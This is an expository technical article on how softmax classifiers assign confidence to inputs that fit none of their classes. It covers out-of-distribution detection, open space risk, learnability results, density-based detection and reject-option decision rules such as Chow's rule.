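# Choosing by relative score when none of the options fits

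## How a classifier turns scores into a choice

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a list of categories its designers fixed in advance. A spam filter, for example, has two categories. A language model chooses each next piece of text in much the same way, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A classifier cannot return anything outside its list, so one built for photographs of cats, dogs and horses will return one of those three when somebody shows it a teapot. It may well return "cat" with a high probability. That probability describes how cat compares with dog and horse, and people are wrong to take it as evidence that the picture shows a cat.

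A system's options are the categories, answers, tools or actions it must choose among. An image classifier's options are its known classes, the ones it learned during training. An unknown input belongs to none of these classes. For the animal classifier, a donkey is a near unknown because it closely resembles a horse, while the teapot is a far unknown.

### From scores to probabilities

For each option the classifier first computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then turns the list of logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. With *K* options and logits *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the probability of option *i* is

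$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the teapot photograph produces logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The last step, argmax, picks the option with the largest value. Exponentials keep the logits in order, so, as the textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* points out, a program that needs only the top option can skip the softmax and compare the logits directly. The softmax is needed to calculate the classifier's confidence, which is the highest probability in the output.

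Subtracting 10 from every logit gives −8, −9 and −10, but the probabilities are still 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Each exponential shrinks by a factor of about 22,000, and so does their sum, so the factor cancels. The same holds for any constant because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Cat leads dog by one point in both lists, so it is *e* ≈ 2.7 times as probable as dog in both. Multiplying the logits does change the probabilities, as *The Z-loss* (2016) notes. Doubling the original 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence from 0.665 to 0.867, although the ranking stays the same.

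Lists of logits that differ by more than a constant shift can also have the same top probability. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of (0.56, −0.98, −0.98) and (0.98, −0.63, −0.50), which both have a top probability of 0.70.

Dividing by the sum forces the outputs to add up to 1. *Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), a study of radio signals, notes that this is reasonable only if the classes cover every case. The 0.665 is therefore best read as a conditional probability, the chance that the picture shows a cat given that it shows a cat, a dog or a horse. That condition is false for the teapot because it is none of the three.

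Real classifiers are sometimes given pictures that fit none of their labels. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult show a photograph of rocks that an image network labelled as a baseball. For *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) trained a small network on the ten handwritten digits and then fed it characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The network gave most of those characters a high probability of being one digit or another.

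### Separate yes-or-no scores

The usual alternative to softmax is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*), which converts each logit separately. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) traces the use of both functions in neural networks to the late 1980s. Sigmoid turns a logit of 2 into 0.88 and a logit of −8 into 0.0003. For the two lists that had identical softmax outputs, it gives cat a high score in one and all three animals low scores in the other. Sigmoid outputs need not sum to 1, which is why *Softmax Regression* prescribes them when several labels can apply to the same input.

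*BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* (Li, Xiao and Shen, 2025) compares how softmax and sigmoid training constrain the scores for a cat photograph. With softmax, the cat score has to exceed the dog and horse scores, while with sigmoids it has to be above zero and the other two below, so zero is the dividing line for every photograph. The paper also analyses the biases, which are constants the classifier adds to each class's score. If training doesn't penalise large biases, softmax has infinitely many equally good solutions that differ only by a constant added to every bias, whereas the sigmoid version has one best solution.

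A sigmoid classifier may not reject the teapot. Its negative examples for "cat" were dogs and horses, so training did not determine the cat score for a teapot. *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (2021) found that sigmoids gave lower confidence on unknown inputs than softmax did. But in their 2017 paper on *DOC*, a sigmoid classifier that sorts documents by topic, Shu, Xu and Liu point out that training pushes known examples well away from the boundary at 0.5. Documents on unfamiliar topics can fall between the boundary and those examples, where the classifier still accepts them.

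Adding an option with a constant score can also restore a softmax's fixed reference point. *Softmax Regression* sets this as an exercise about a shopper who may take an apple, an orange or neither, with "neither" fixed at 0. In the animal classifier, the same option would have a probability of 0.083 when the animal logits are (2, 1, 0) and 0.9995 when they are (−8, −9, −10). According to Dhamija and colleagues, early users of softmax already tried such a fixed term and interpreted it as "none of the above". This approach again depends on the training data. Animal photographs only push the animal logits up relative to the fixed score, so without some examples that fit no class, training doesn't teach the classifier to keep those logits low for a teapot.

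### What training leaves open

The standard training objective for softmax is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct option. Training lowers this loss using its gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each logit. For each option, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the label, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. If a photograph shows a cat and the logits for cat, dog and horse are (2, 1, 0), the gradient is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090). The gradient sums to zero for every photograph, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so do the labels. Training therefore pushes the cat logit up by exactly as much as it pushes the dog and horse logits down combined.

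Cross-entropy therefore never directly sets the common level of the logits. In *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, Kim (2026) states that the derivative of the loss with respect to a constant added to all the logits is exactly zero. According to *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026), random noise in the training steps and weight decay (a routine that shrinks a network's weights) can still shift the average logit, and cross-entropy does not push it back.

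Some training methods do control the overall level of the scores. Google trained its language model PaLM with an extra penalty that keeps the logarithm of the softmax denominator near a target, for numerical stability. This penalty is also called Z-loss, but it differs from the 2016 loss of that name. Because the target is the same for every input, the penalty does not specifically train the model to give a cat and a teapot different score levels.

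Even without such control, the level may carry information about the input. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) describes a second network that rebuilt photographs from a classifier's logits. When the researchers added a constant to all the logits of a classifier trained to resist adversarial images, the rebuilt pictures changed mainly in contrast and sharpness. Brightening the original photograph also shifted the logits. The loss doesn't require this, and the researchers consider it a side effect of how training proceeds.

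It is less clear whether the average logit helps with unknown inputs. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) reports higher average logits for correctly classified handwritten digits than for every other kind of image in the test, a difference that vanished after the softmax. Liang and colleagues found that average logits are often similar for known and unknown inputs, but that the pattern of logits across the classes differs. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the top logit averaged 9.02 on known classes and 5.51 on photographs of house numbers, while the other nine averaged −0.12 and 0.84. The average over all ten logits was therefore slightly higher for the house numbers, the reverse of the 2019 result.

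Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, study the internal features from which a network computes its logits. Changes in some directions there barely affect the output, and one of these directions corresponds to the common shift. They found such directions useful for spotting inputs far from the training data, and suggest this is because training has changed them little. The common shift therefore probably carries some information about whether an input is unfamiliar, but a raw average of the logits looks like an unreliable way to recover it.

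### Three situations behind one output

A classifier can output about 0.5 for cat, 0.5 for dog and almost 0 for horse in at least three situations.

Both options may fit equally well, as with a blurred photo of an animal that could be either. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of classifiers that can decline to answer, describes this as an overlap between classes, which more training data will not remove. An even split is then the right output. Training with cross-entropy also encourages scores that match how often each class occurs. If 60% of garments that look a certain way are shirts and 40% are T-shirts, the expected loss is lowest when the classifier outputs 0.6 and 0.4.

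The right option may also be on the list, but the classifier cannot recognise it. For example, any person could see that the animal is a dog, but the classifier handles dogs of that shape badly. The survey's example is a model that can draw only straight boundaries when the true boundary is curved. A better model would solve the problem, and a better photograph might too.

A classifier that can only choose between cat and dog may also be given a picture of a teapot. A sharper photograph or a tie-break between the two labels would not help, and the only good responses are to add an option or decline to choose. In the survey, "novelty rejection" means declining because an input is too unlike the training data, while "ambiguity rejection" means declining because the classes overlap or the model is unsuitable. Novelty in this sense is slightly broader than having no option that fits, because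 a cat of a very rare breed may be unlike anything in the training data even though "cat" is still the correct label.

Softmax is fairly good at detecting ambiguity. In the image tests of *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022), measures based on softmax separated ambiguous pictures from ordinary ones well. Measures of distance from the training data missed the ambiguous pictures, though they did detect pictures unlike the training data.

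*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) reports the entropy of a digit classifier's output, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly. Entropy was high for ambiguous digits. For pictures of clothing it was arbitrary, and the same picture could get a high value from one network and a low value from another trained on the same data. An even split may therefore come from any of the three situations, and a confident output does not rule out an input that fits none of the options, such as the teapot.

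Scoring each option separately with a sigmoid would distinguish some of these cases. Softmax turns logits of (3, 3, −4) and (−3, −3, −10) into the same probabilities, split almost evenly between cat and dog. Sigmoids give cat and dog 0.95 each for the first list and 0.05 each for the second.

### Terms and measures

Open-set recognition means classifying inputs from known classes and rejecting inputs from unknown ones. For example, a system trained on cats, dogs and horses should label those animals and reject a teapot. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that come from a different source than the training data, whether or not their class is new. A charcoal sketch of a cat is OOD for a classifier of photographs, even though "cat" is one of its options. Usage varies, however. Liang and colleagues count an input as OOD only if its true label is outside the known classes,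 which makes the two tasks nearly the same.

Abstention is declining to choose, whether by rejecting the input, asking for help or stopping. A system abstains when it sends a human sorter the teapot photograph or a blurred photograph of a cat. Bendale and Boult stress the difference between these two cases. They argue that a minimum confidence rejects uncertain predictions, but that only a small fraction of unknown inputs produce uncertain predictions.

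Five measures recur in the evidence. The examples use invented numbers.

| Measure | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and how often they prove right | Of 100 animal photographs labelled with confidence 0.8, 80 have the right label |
| AUROC | The chance that a detection score ranks a random known input above a random unknown one; 0.5 is guessing | Two animals score 0.9 and 0.6, two teapots 0.7 and 0.4; three of the four pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75 |
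| FPR95 | The share of unknown inputs that get through when the threshold lets through 95% of known ones | The threshold passes 95 of 100 animals and 40 of 100 teapots, so FPR95 is 40% |
| Coverage | The share of inputs on which a system acts | The system labels 80 of 100 photographs and hands over 20, so coverage is 80% |
| Selective risk | The error rate on that share | 4 of the 80 labels are wrong, so selective risk is 5% |

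AUROC summarises the ranking over all thresholds, while FPR95 measures performance at one demanding threshold, so the same detector can seem decent on one and poor on the other. Liang and colleagues tested plain softmax confidence on a network trained on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. Over six sets of unknown images, the average AUROC was 0.786, far better than guessing, but the average FPR95 was 57%, so more than half of the unknown images were accepted as known at that threshold.

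A higher threshold usually reduces errors by reducing the number of answers, so selective risk and coverage tend to fall together. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between reject rate and error rate. Neither coverage nor selective risk is very informative alone. For example, a system that abstains on everything makes no errors but has zero coverage.

Good calibration doesn't show that a classifier's confidence is reliable on inputs outside its classes. Researchers normally measure calibration on new examples of the known classes, so a classifier for cats, dogs and horses is tested on animals but not teapots. Two classifiers could agree on every animal photograph, and so have identical calibration scores, but treat teapots in opposite ways. A softmax classifier with three classes also can't be calibrated on teapots, because every label it could give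 them is wrong. Its confidence should be zero, but the highest of three softmax probabilities is always at least one third. When some inputs fit none of the classes, a classifier calibrated on animals is therefore right less often than its confidence implies. If 100 photographs all get a confidence of 0.9, and 10 of them show no cat, dog or horse, a classifier perfectly calibrated on animals is right about 81 of them instead of 90.

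Mukhoti and colleagues compared an ordinary softmax network with SNGP, a design whose output layer takes account of distance from the training data. Both were trained on CIFAR-10. The softmax network's confidence matched its accuracy more closely on the known classes, with an average gap of 0.85 percentage points against 1.8 for SNGP. However, it was worse at telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, with an AUROC of 0.894 against 0.911.

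## What can be proved about softmax confidence on inputs outside the classes

The animal classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.665 for the teapot on the assumption that the picture shows a cat, a dog or a horse. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, lets us write down what that assumption leaves out.

### The factor that softmax omits

Let *x* be a photograph, and call it known if it shows one of the *K* classes. The probability that it shows class *k* is then a product:

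$$P(k \mid x) = P(k \mid x, \text{known}) \times P(\text{known} \mid x)$$

The softmax output estimates only how likely each class is if the picture shows one of the three animals. Suppose the output for "cat" is about 0.7 on the picture of the teapot, and the probability that the picture shows any of the three animals is 0.01. Then the probability of "cat" is about 0.007, and the probability that the picture shows none of the three is 0.99.

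Bayes' rule gives the odds that the photograph is unknown:

$$\frac{P(\text{unknown} \mid x)}{P(\text{known} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{p(x \mid \text{unknown})}{p(x \mid \text{known})}$$

Here π is the share of unknown inputs among all those the system receives, and each *p* is a density, which measures how concentrated inputs of that kind are around *x*. Photographs of cats, dogs and horses help estimate *p*(*x* | known) but provide no information about π or *p*(*x* | unknown).

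Suppose two animal shelters use the same classifier, which has no class for donkeys. Donkeys appear in 1% of the photographs at one shelter and 50% at the other. Both shelters run the same photograph through the classifier, and photographs like it are twice as common among donkeys as among the animals that do have a class. The probability that it shows a donkey is 2% at the first shelter and 67% at the second, but the classifier's output is the same at both.

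In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of methods that fit many models to the same data and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an input is unknown. They argue that with unlimited data on the known classes, the models would converge and stop disagreeing, even though unknown inputs would still exist. This assumes that enough data rules out all but one model. A very flexible family could contain models that agree on every animal photograph and still disagree about teapots.

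### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that many ReLU networks assign one label a confidence close to 1 when the input is far enough from their training data. These networks are built from units that pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero.

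As long as the same units stay switched on, such a network is affine, meaning that each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The possible on-off patterns divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Multiplying an input by a growing number *t* moves it outwards along a ray from the origin. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the ray eventually stays within one of them. There, every logit changes at a constant rate as *t* grows, and the gap between any two logits with different rates grows without limit.

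For example, if the logits of two classes are 3*t* and *t*, the gap is 2*t* and the confidence is 1/(1 + *e*^(−2*t*)), which is 0.88 at *t* = 1, 0.98 at *t* = 2 and 0.99995 at *t* = 5. In general, for almost every starting input, the confidence in some class tends to 1 as *t* grows. The theorem requires that no region gives two classes identical weights. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition, since it is hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it in all of its outermost regions.

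Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature can slow the rise in confidence but not prevent it. With a temperature of 10, the confidence in the example reaches 0.99995 at *t* = 50 instead of *t* = 5. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't catch these inputs, because their confidence is high. Separate sigmoid scores avoid the problem along some rays, where they are low for every class. If the logits were −*t* and −3*t*, softmax confidence would rise exactly as before, but at *t* = 5 the sigmoid scores would be 0.007 and 0.0000003. With logits of 3*t* and *t*, both sigmoid scores would approach 1.

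Other designs behave differently. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its logits from the distance between the input and stored training examples, and each example's contribution fades to zero as the distance grows. Far from all of them the logits are nearly equal, so each of the *K* classes gets a probability close to 1/*K*. Hein and colleagues proved that every probability is within ε of 1/*K* once the distance *r* to the nearest training example satisfies

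$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left(\frac{\alpha}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}\right)$$

where γ sets how fast the contributions fade and α measures how much the weights differ between classes. With three classes, γ = 1 and α = 10, a distance of 2.42 is enough to bring all three probabilities within 0.01 of one third.

The ReLU theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A photograph of a teapot lies within the same bounds as the photographs of cats. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images. They proposed training the network to assign equal probabilities to all classes on noise images and on the most confidently classified image they could find near each one. This lowered confidence on noise and on images from unrelated classification tasks, but they did not prove that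 it would do so for images such as the teapot photograph.

The thesis *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) extends the result to several other uncertainty scores, including some that combine several ReLU networks. It proves that, under similar assumptions, these scores also settle at fixed values as an input feature grows. Averaging over networks therefore doesn't ensure that uncertainty keeps rising with distance. Smooth activation functions are harder to analyse. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) discusses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU whose output grows for large positive inputs and approaches zero for large negative ones. Based on a single unit, a GELU network might be expected to level off in one direction, but the network measured in the paper diverged in both.

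### Open space risk

A classifier could avoid runaway confidence by refusing to label anything too far from its training examples. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, turned this idea into a quantity that training can reduce. They call the region far from known examples open space, and define open space risk as the fraction of the region labelled "cat" that is open space:

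$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

The function *f* equals 1 where the classifier accepts an input as a cat and 0 elsewhere. *O* is the open space that the classifier labels "cat", and *S*_O is a large ball containing both *O* and the training cats. If the classifier accepts 50 units of area and 5 lie near training cats, its open space risk is 45/50, or 0.9.

The paper's main target was the linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary and accepts everything on one side. Suppose the training cats occupy 10 units of area and the boundary runs through the centre of a disc of radius 10. The accepted half of the disc has an area of 157, so the risk is 0.94. At radius 100 it is 0.9994. In one of the paper's illustrations, a raccoon falls on the "dog" side of such a boundary because no training example on that side marks where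 dogs end.

Scheirer and colleagues define open-set recognition as minimising a weighted sum of open space risk and error on the training data. Without the second term, a classifier could shrink its accepted region until it rejected most real cats. Their method adds a second plane parallel to the first and accepts only the slab between them. A slab is smaller than a half-space but still extends to infinity. Some later methods accept only a bounded region, and there is a proof that OpenMax, a replacement for the softmax layer, has bounded open space risk.

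If the accepted region is bounded, the classifier rejects every input beyond some distance, which rules out the runaway confidence described by the ReLU theorem. However, a donkey can still fall well inside the region accepted as "horse". Open space risk measures volume, not how often inputs occur, so a small accepted region may contain most of the unknown inputs that a system meets. Scheirer and colleagues present their formula as only one possibility and note that it does not include class probabilities or densities.

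Distance also depends on the space in which the classifier measures it. Many methods use a network's internal features, and a network trained only to separate cats, dogs and horses may give a teapot features close to a cat's. According to *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026), methods that apply one threshold to a single score commonly accept unknown inputs that resemble known classes, and do so with high confidence. Stronger feature extractors can make this worse, according to the paper.

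### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) use learning theory to study whether any method could reliably reject inputs from new classes after training only on known ones. The work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extends their 2022 conference paper. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best available classifier as the training set grows. The same rate of improvement must hold for every combination of known and unknown inputs under consideration, and for any share of unknown inputs.

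Detection is not learnable if every combination of known and unknown classes is allowed, because the same input could then come from either. Suppose 10% of horse photographs and 50% of donkey photographs look alike. If donkeys make up 10% of all the photographs and horses the rest, lookalike horses are 9% of the total and lookalike donkeys are 5%, so the classifier should accept the lookalikes. If donkeys make up half, the shares are 5% and 25%, so the classifier should reject them. The training set contains only horses and is the same in both cases, so no algorithm can get both right.

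Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection is unlearnable if the available classifiers have a finite VC dimension and can accept infinitely many inputs, provided that for each input at least one of them would reject it. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability in ordinary classification, but not in detection, because a classifier that generalises must accept some inputs it has never seen, and the unknown inputs may be among them. They prove similar results when AUROC replaces the error rate.

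For standard ReLU networks, including those that reject by softmax confidence, learnability without overlap requires a finite set of possible inputs. Digital images formally meet this condition. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10^7398 possible images. But with a single known class, the theorem for finite inputs also requires classifiers that can represent almost every way of dividing those images into known and unknown. It is unclear what this guarantees for a training set of 50,000 photographs.

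More useful guarantees come from restricting the problem. If the known data has only finitely many possible distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds: for each known distribution, one classifier must come arbitrarily close to the best possible performance on the known inputs and on every set of unknown inputs that might accompany them. Detection is also learnable, with suitable classifiers, when known and unknown inputs are always at least a distance τ apart. Fang and colleagues associate this case with far unknowns. They describe the theory of near unknowns, which may overlap with known classes, as an open question.

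*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition by letting an algorithm keep drawing training examples until it has enough, with no limit fixed in advance. The table gives the results.

| Assumption about known and unknown inputs | Learnable with no limit fixed in advance? | Learnable from a sample size fixed in advance? |
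|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No | No |
| They are more than τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the known inputs fit within a fixed diameter |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one group varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the known inputs fit within a fixed diameter |
| They do not overlap, and the known inputs fill a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| As in the previous row, and the known inputs have a density | Yes | No, even within a fixed diameter |

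The result in the first row disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper. The result in the second row follows from a simple detector that accepts exactly the inputs within τ of a training example. If unknown inputs are always more than τ from known ones, this detector never accepts an unknown input. At first it wrongly rejects many cats, but it rejects fewer as examples accumulate. If the cats can be spread over an unlimited area, nobody can say beforehand how many examples will be enough.

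This detector requires the value of τ and can need an enormous number of examples. Dividing a cube into cells a tenth as wide takes 10^*d* cells in *d* dimensions, or 10^3072 for small colour images. Real photographs occupy only a tiny part of that space, which is presumably why methods based on distance work at all.

### Density as an absolute score

Softmax compares the classes with one another, so an obvious fix is to estimate the density *p*(*x* | known) and reject inputs where it is low. This density is an absolute score that doesn't depend on which class scores highest. Generative models, which learn to produce new examples resembling their training data, can often calculate or approximate it.

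Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs, then measured the likelihood it assigned to new CIFAR-10 photographs and to photographs of house numbers. In bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, the new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Over 3,072 dimensions the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the likelihood of a typical house number was roughly 2^3300 times that of a typical new CIFAR-10 photograph. Two other types of generative model gave the same ranking, and averaging five Glow models barely changed the gap. When Glow was trained on house numbers instead, it did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs.

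Their explanation is that the house numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less, so they sit near the middle of the distribution. Making images greyer, which moves them further towards the middle, raised their likelihood. In a bell curve with 3,072 dimensions, an input at the exact centre has the highest possible density but would practically never occur. Almost all samples lie about 55 standard deviations from the centre, because small deviations in thousands of dimensions add up.

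A follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), proposed checking whether an input's likelihood is close to the usual value, which flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. This detected the unknown images in several of the difficult cases. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) instead combines the likelihood with an estimate of the number of independent directions in which the model's images can vary near the input. The paper's explanation is that a model can assign high density to a region with so little volume that it almost never produces images from it.

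Not all density models fail on these images. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that some energy-based models do rank them lower, but its experiments suggest that the densities those models assign to unfamiliar images can be inaccurate. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes generative models as worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs than dedicated discriminative models.

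Better density estimates may not solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Suppose 90% of inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other 10% between 1 and 2, so the densities are 0.9 and 0.1. Stretching the first interval to 18 times its length loses no information, but it lowers the first density to 0.05 while the second stays at 0.1, so the rare inputs now have twice the density of the common ones.

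Le Lan and Dinh prove that a reversible change of coordinates can give the inputs almost any ranking by density. One such change makes the density equal everywhere, so every input looks typical and the typicality check fails too. They argue that storing a photograph of a teapot in another format doesn't make the teapot more or less of an anomaly, so a sound method shouldn't depend on the choice of coordinates. The same objection applies to distance and volume, and therefore to τ and open space risk.

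One reply is that if the known classes could never produce the teapot photograph, its true density is zero in any coordinates. A perfect density model would then detect it, and the failures of real models would be due to estimation errors. Le Lan and Dinh cite concurrent work that reaches this conclusion, but answer that even slight random noise in the pixels would make every image possible under either source. The teapot's density might still be extremely small, so the dispute depends partly on whether anyone would choose the extreme coordinates needed to reverse the ranking.

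Li and colleagues give an example in which a better density model is a worse detector, even with the coordinates fixed. Known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unknown inputs one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Detecting unknown inputs by their low density under the correct model of the known inputs gives an AUROC of 0.86, because large negative numbers also have low density. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, reaches 0.92 because its density falls as the numbers get larger.

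The ratio *p*(*x* | unknown)/*p*(*x* | known) avoids both problems. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Ranking inputs by the true ratio also gives the best achievable AUROC. But calculating the ratio requires an explicit guess about what unknown inputs look like, because it includes *p*(*x* | unknown), the term missing from the softmax output. Training a none-of-the-above option on examples of unknown inputs is one way to make that guess. Li and colleagues found that such an option works well only when later unknown inputs resemble those examples.

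### Applying the theorems to trained networks

The impossibility theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible kind of unknown input, but a particular detector may still reject nearly all inputs of one unknown kind, such as teapots. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and the usual benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a clear separation between known and unknown inputs. Training data can't be used to confirm that separation because it contains no unknown inputs.

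Once somebody has collected unknown inputs, theory can turn measurements on them into a guarantee. *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for models that score how well a picture matches a written description of each class. If known inputs score higher than unknown ones by γ on average, and the difference between a random known score and a random unknown score has variance ν, then

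$$\text{AUROC} \ge \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2+\nu}$$

An average gap of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05 guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.8. The bound is conservative, since the AUROC would be about 0.98 if the differences followed a bell curve. It also applies only to unknown inputs with that gap and variance. A detector that passes a test on teapots could have a much smaller gap on donkeys, so someone would have to measure that gap too.

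## Decision rules for declining to choose

A classifier that estimates how likely it is to be right still needs a rule for when to act on that estimate. The standard rule compares the harm from an error with the harm from declining. This rule works only if the estimate allows for inputs that fit none of the options.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970. Suppose a correct choice costs nothing, an error costs 1 and declining costs *c*. If the top option has probability *p*, acting on it goes wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of acting is also 1 − *p*. Declining costs *c* whatever the input shows. Acting is at least as good as declining when 1 − *p* ≤ *c*, which means

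$$p \ge 1-c$$

If sending a photograph to a human sorter costs a fifth as much as a wrong label, *c* is 0.2, and the animal classifier should label only photographs on which its confidence is at least 0.8. If it gives a blurred picture a 0.5 probability of being a cat and 0.5 of being a dog, labelling the picture has an expected cost of 0.5, which is more than 0.2, so the picture goes to the sorter. Only the ratio of the two costs matters. With three options, the top probability is always at least one third, so the classifier never needs to decline if declining costs at least two thirds as much as an error.

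No other rule has a lower expected loss if *p* is the true probability that the top option is right. Softmax confidence can equal that probability only when one of the options fits.

### When no option may fit

Suppose the classifier gives a photograph a confidence of 0.95 for "horse". The expected cost of acting appears to be 0.05, far below 0.2, so under Chow's rule the classifier should act. Now suppose that 10% of the photographs it receives show none of its three animals, and that photographs like this one are five times as common among those as among cats, dogs and horses. Bayes' rule gives the odds that nothing on the list fits:

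$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times 5 \approx 0.56$$

This gives a probability of 0.36 that none of the options fits. The three animals share the other 0.64, and "horse" gets 95% of that, or 0.61. Choosing "horse" therefore has an expected loss of 0.39, almost twice the loss from declining, so the classifier should decline.

A stricter confidence threshold would not fix this. Even if the softmax gave "horse" a probability of 1, the classifier should decline any photograph that is more than 2.25 times as common among unknown inputs as among known ones. But if only 1% of inputs were unknown, the original photograph would have a 0.90 chance of showing a horse, and the classifier should act.

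Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule for the general case. It separates three costs: ε₁ for declining a known input, ε₂ for acting on an unknown one and ε₃ for declining an unknown one. The classifier should act when

$$r(x) + (\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x) < \varepsilon_1$$

Here *r*(*x*) is the expected cost of choosing the best option if the input is known, π is the share of unknown inputs, and *g*(*x*) is the ratio *p*(*x* | unknown)/*p*(*x* | known). For the horse photograph, *r* is 0.05, *g* is 5, ε₂ is 1 and both costs of declining are 0.2. The left side is 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.56, or about 0.49, well above 0.2. If there are no unknown inputs, π is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's rule.

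A detector that measures only one of the two terms can do badly. Franc and colleagues constructed a test with three overlapping known classes on a number line and a narrow cluster of unknown inputs at the centre of one class. They required each rule to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of unknown ones. Ranking by *r* alone could not meet those limits. Ranking by *g* alone met them with an error rate of 15.7% on the accepted known inputs, and the best combination of *r* and *g* lowered that rate to 13.3%.

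### Estimating the missing numbers

The rule requires numbers that few designers have. The costs can be hard to compare because they are in different units, such as a sorter's minutes and an animal's health. Franc and colleagues therefore offer a version in which the designer sets limits on the shares of known and unknown inputs accepted, as in their number-line test. The best rule for this version no longer depends on π, but it still requires *g*, because it adds a multiple of *g* to *r*.

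*SCOD*, a follow-up by Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), notes that the share of unknown inputs is unknown and often changes over time. It also proves that Fang and colleagues' impossibility result applies to learning this rule from known inputs alone. It proposes recording unlabelled inputs while the classifier is in use, then training a second model to tell them from the original training data.

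This works because the recordings mix known and unknown inputs. If the known inputs are like those in training, a photograph's density among the recordings, divided by its density in the training data, is

$$1-\pi+\pi\,g(x)$$

For the horse photograph, the ratio is 0.9 + 0.5, or 1.4. Anyone who knows π can recover *g* from it. Even without π, a ratio of 1.4 implies odds of at least 0.4 that the photograph is unknown, enough to justify declining at a penalty of 0.2. The method's weakness is its assumption about known inputs. A new camera could also make some photographs more common in the recordings than in the training data, and the method would wrongly count that change as evidence of unknown animals.

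*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) describes systems that match faces, voices, whales or texts against a gallery of known identities or topics, represented as points on a high-dimensional sphere. The method assumes that half of all inputs are unknown and that unknown identities are spread evenly over the sphere. From these assumptions, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each input is unknown.

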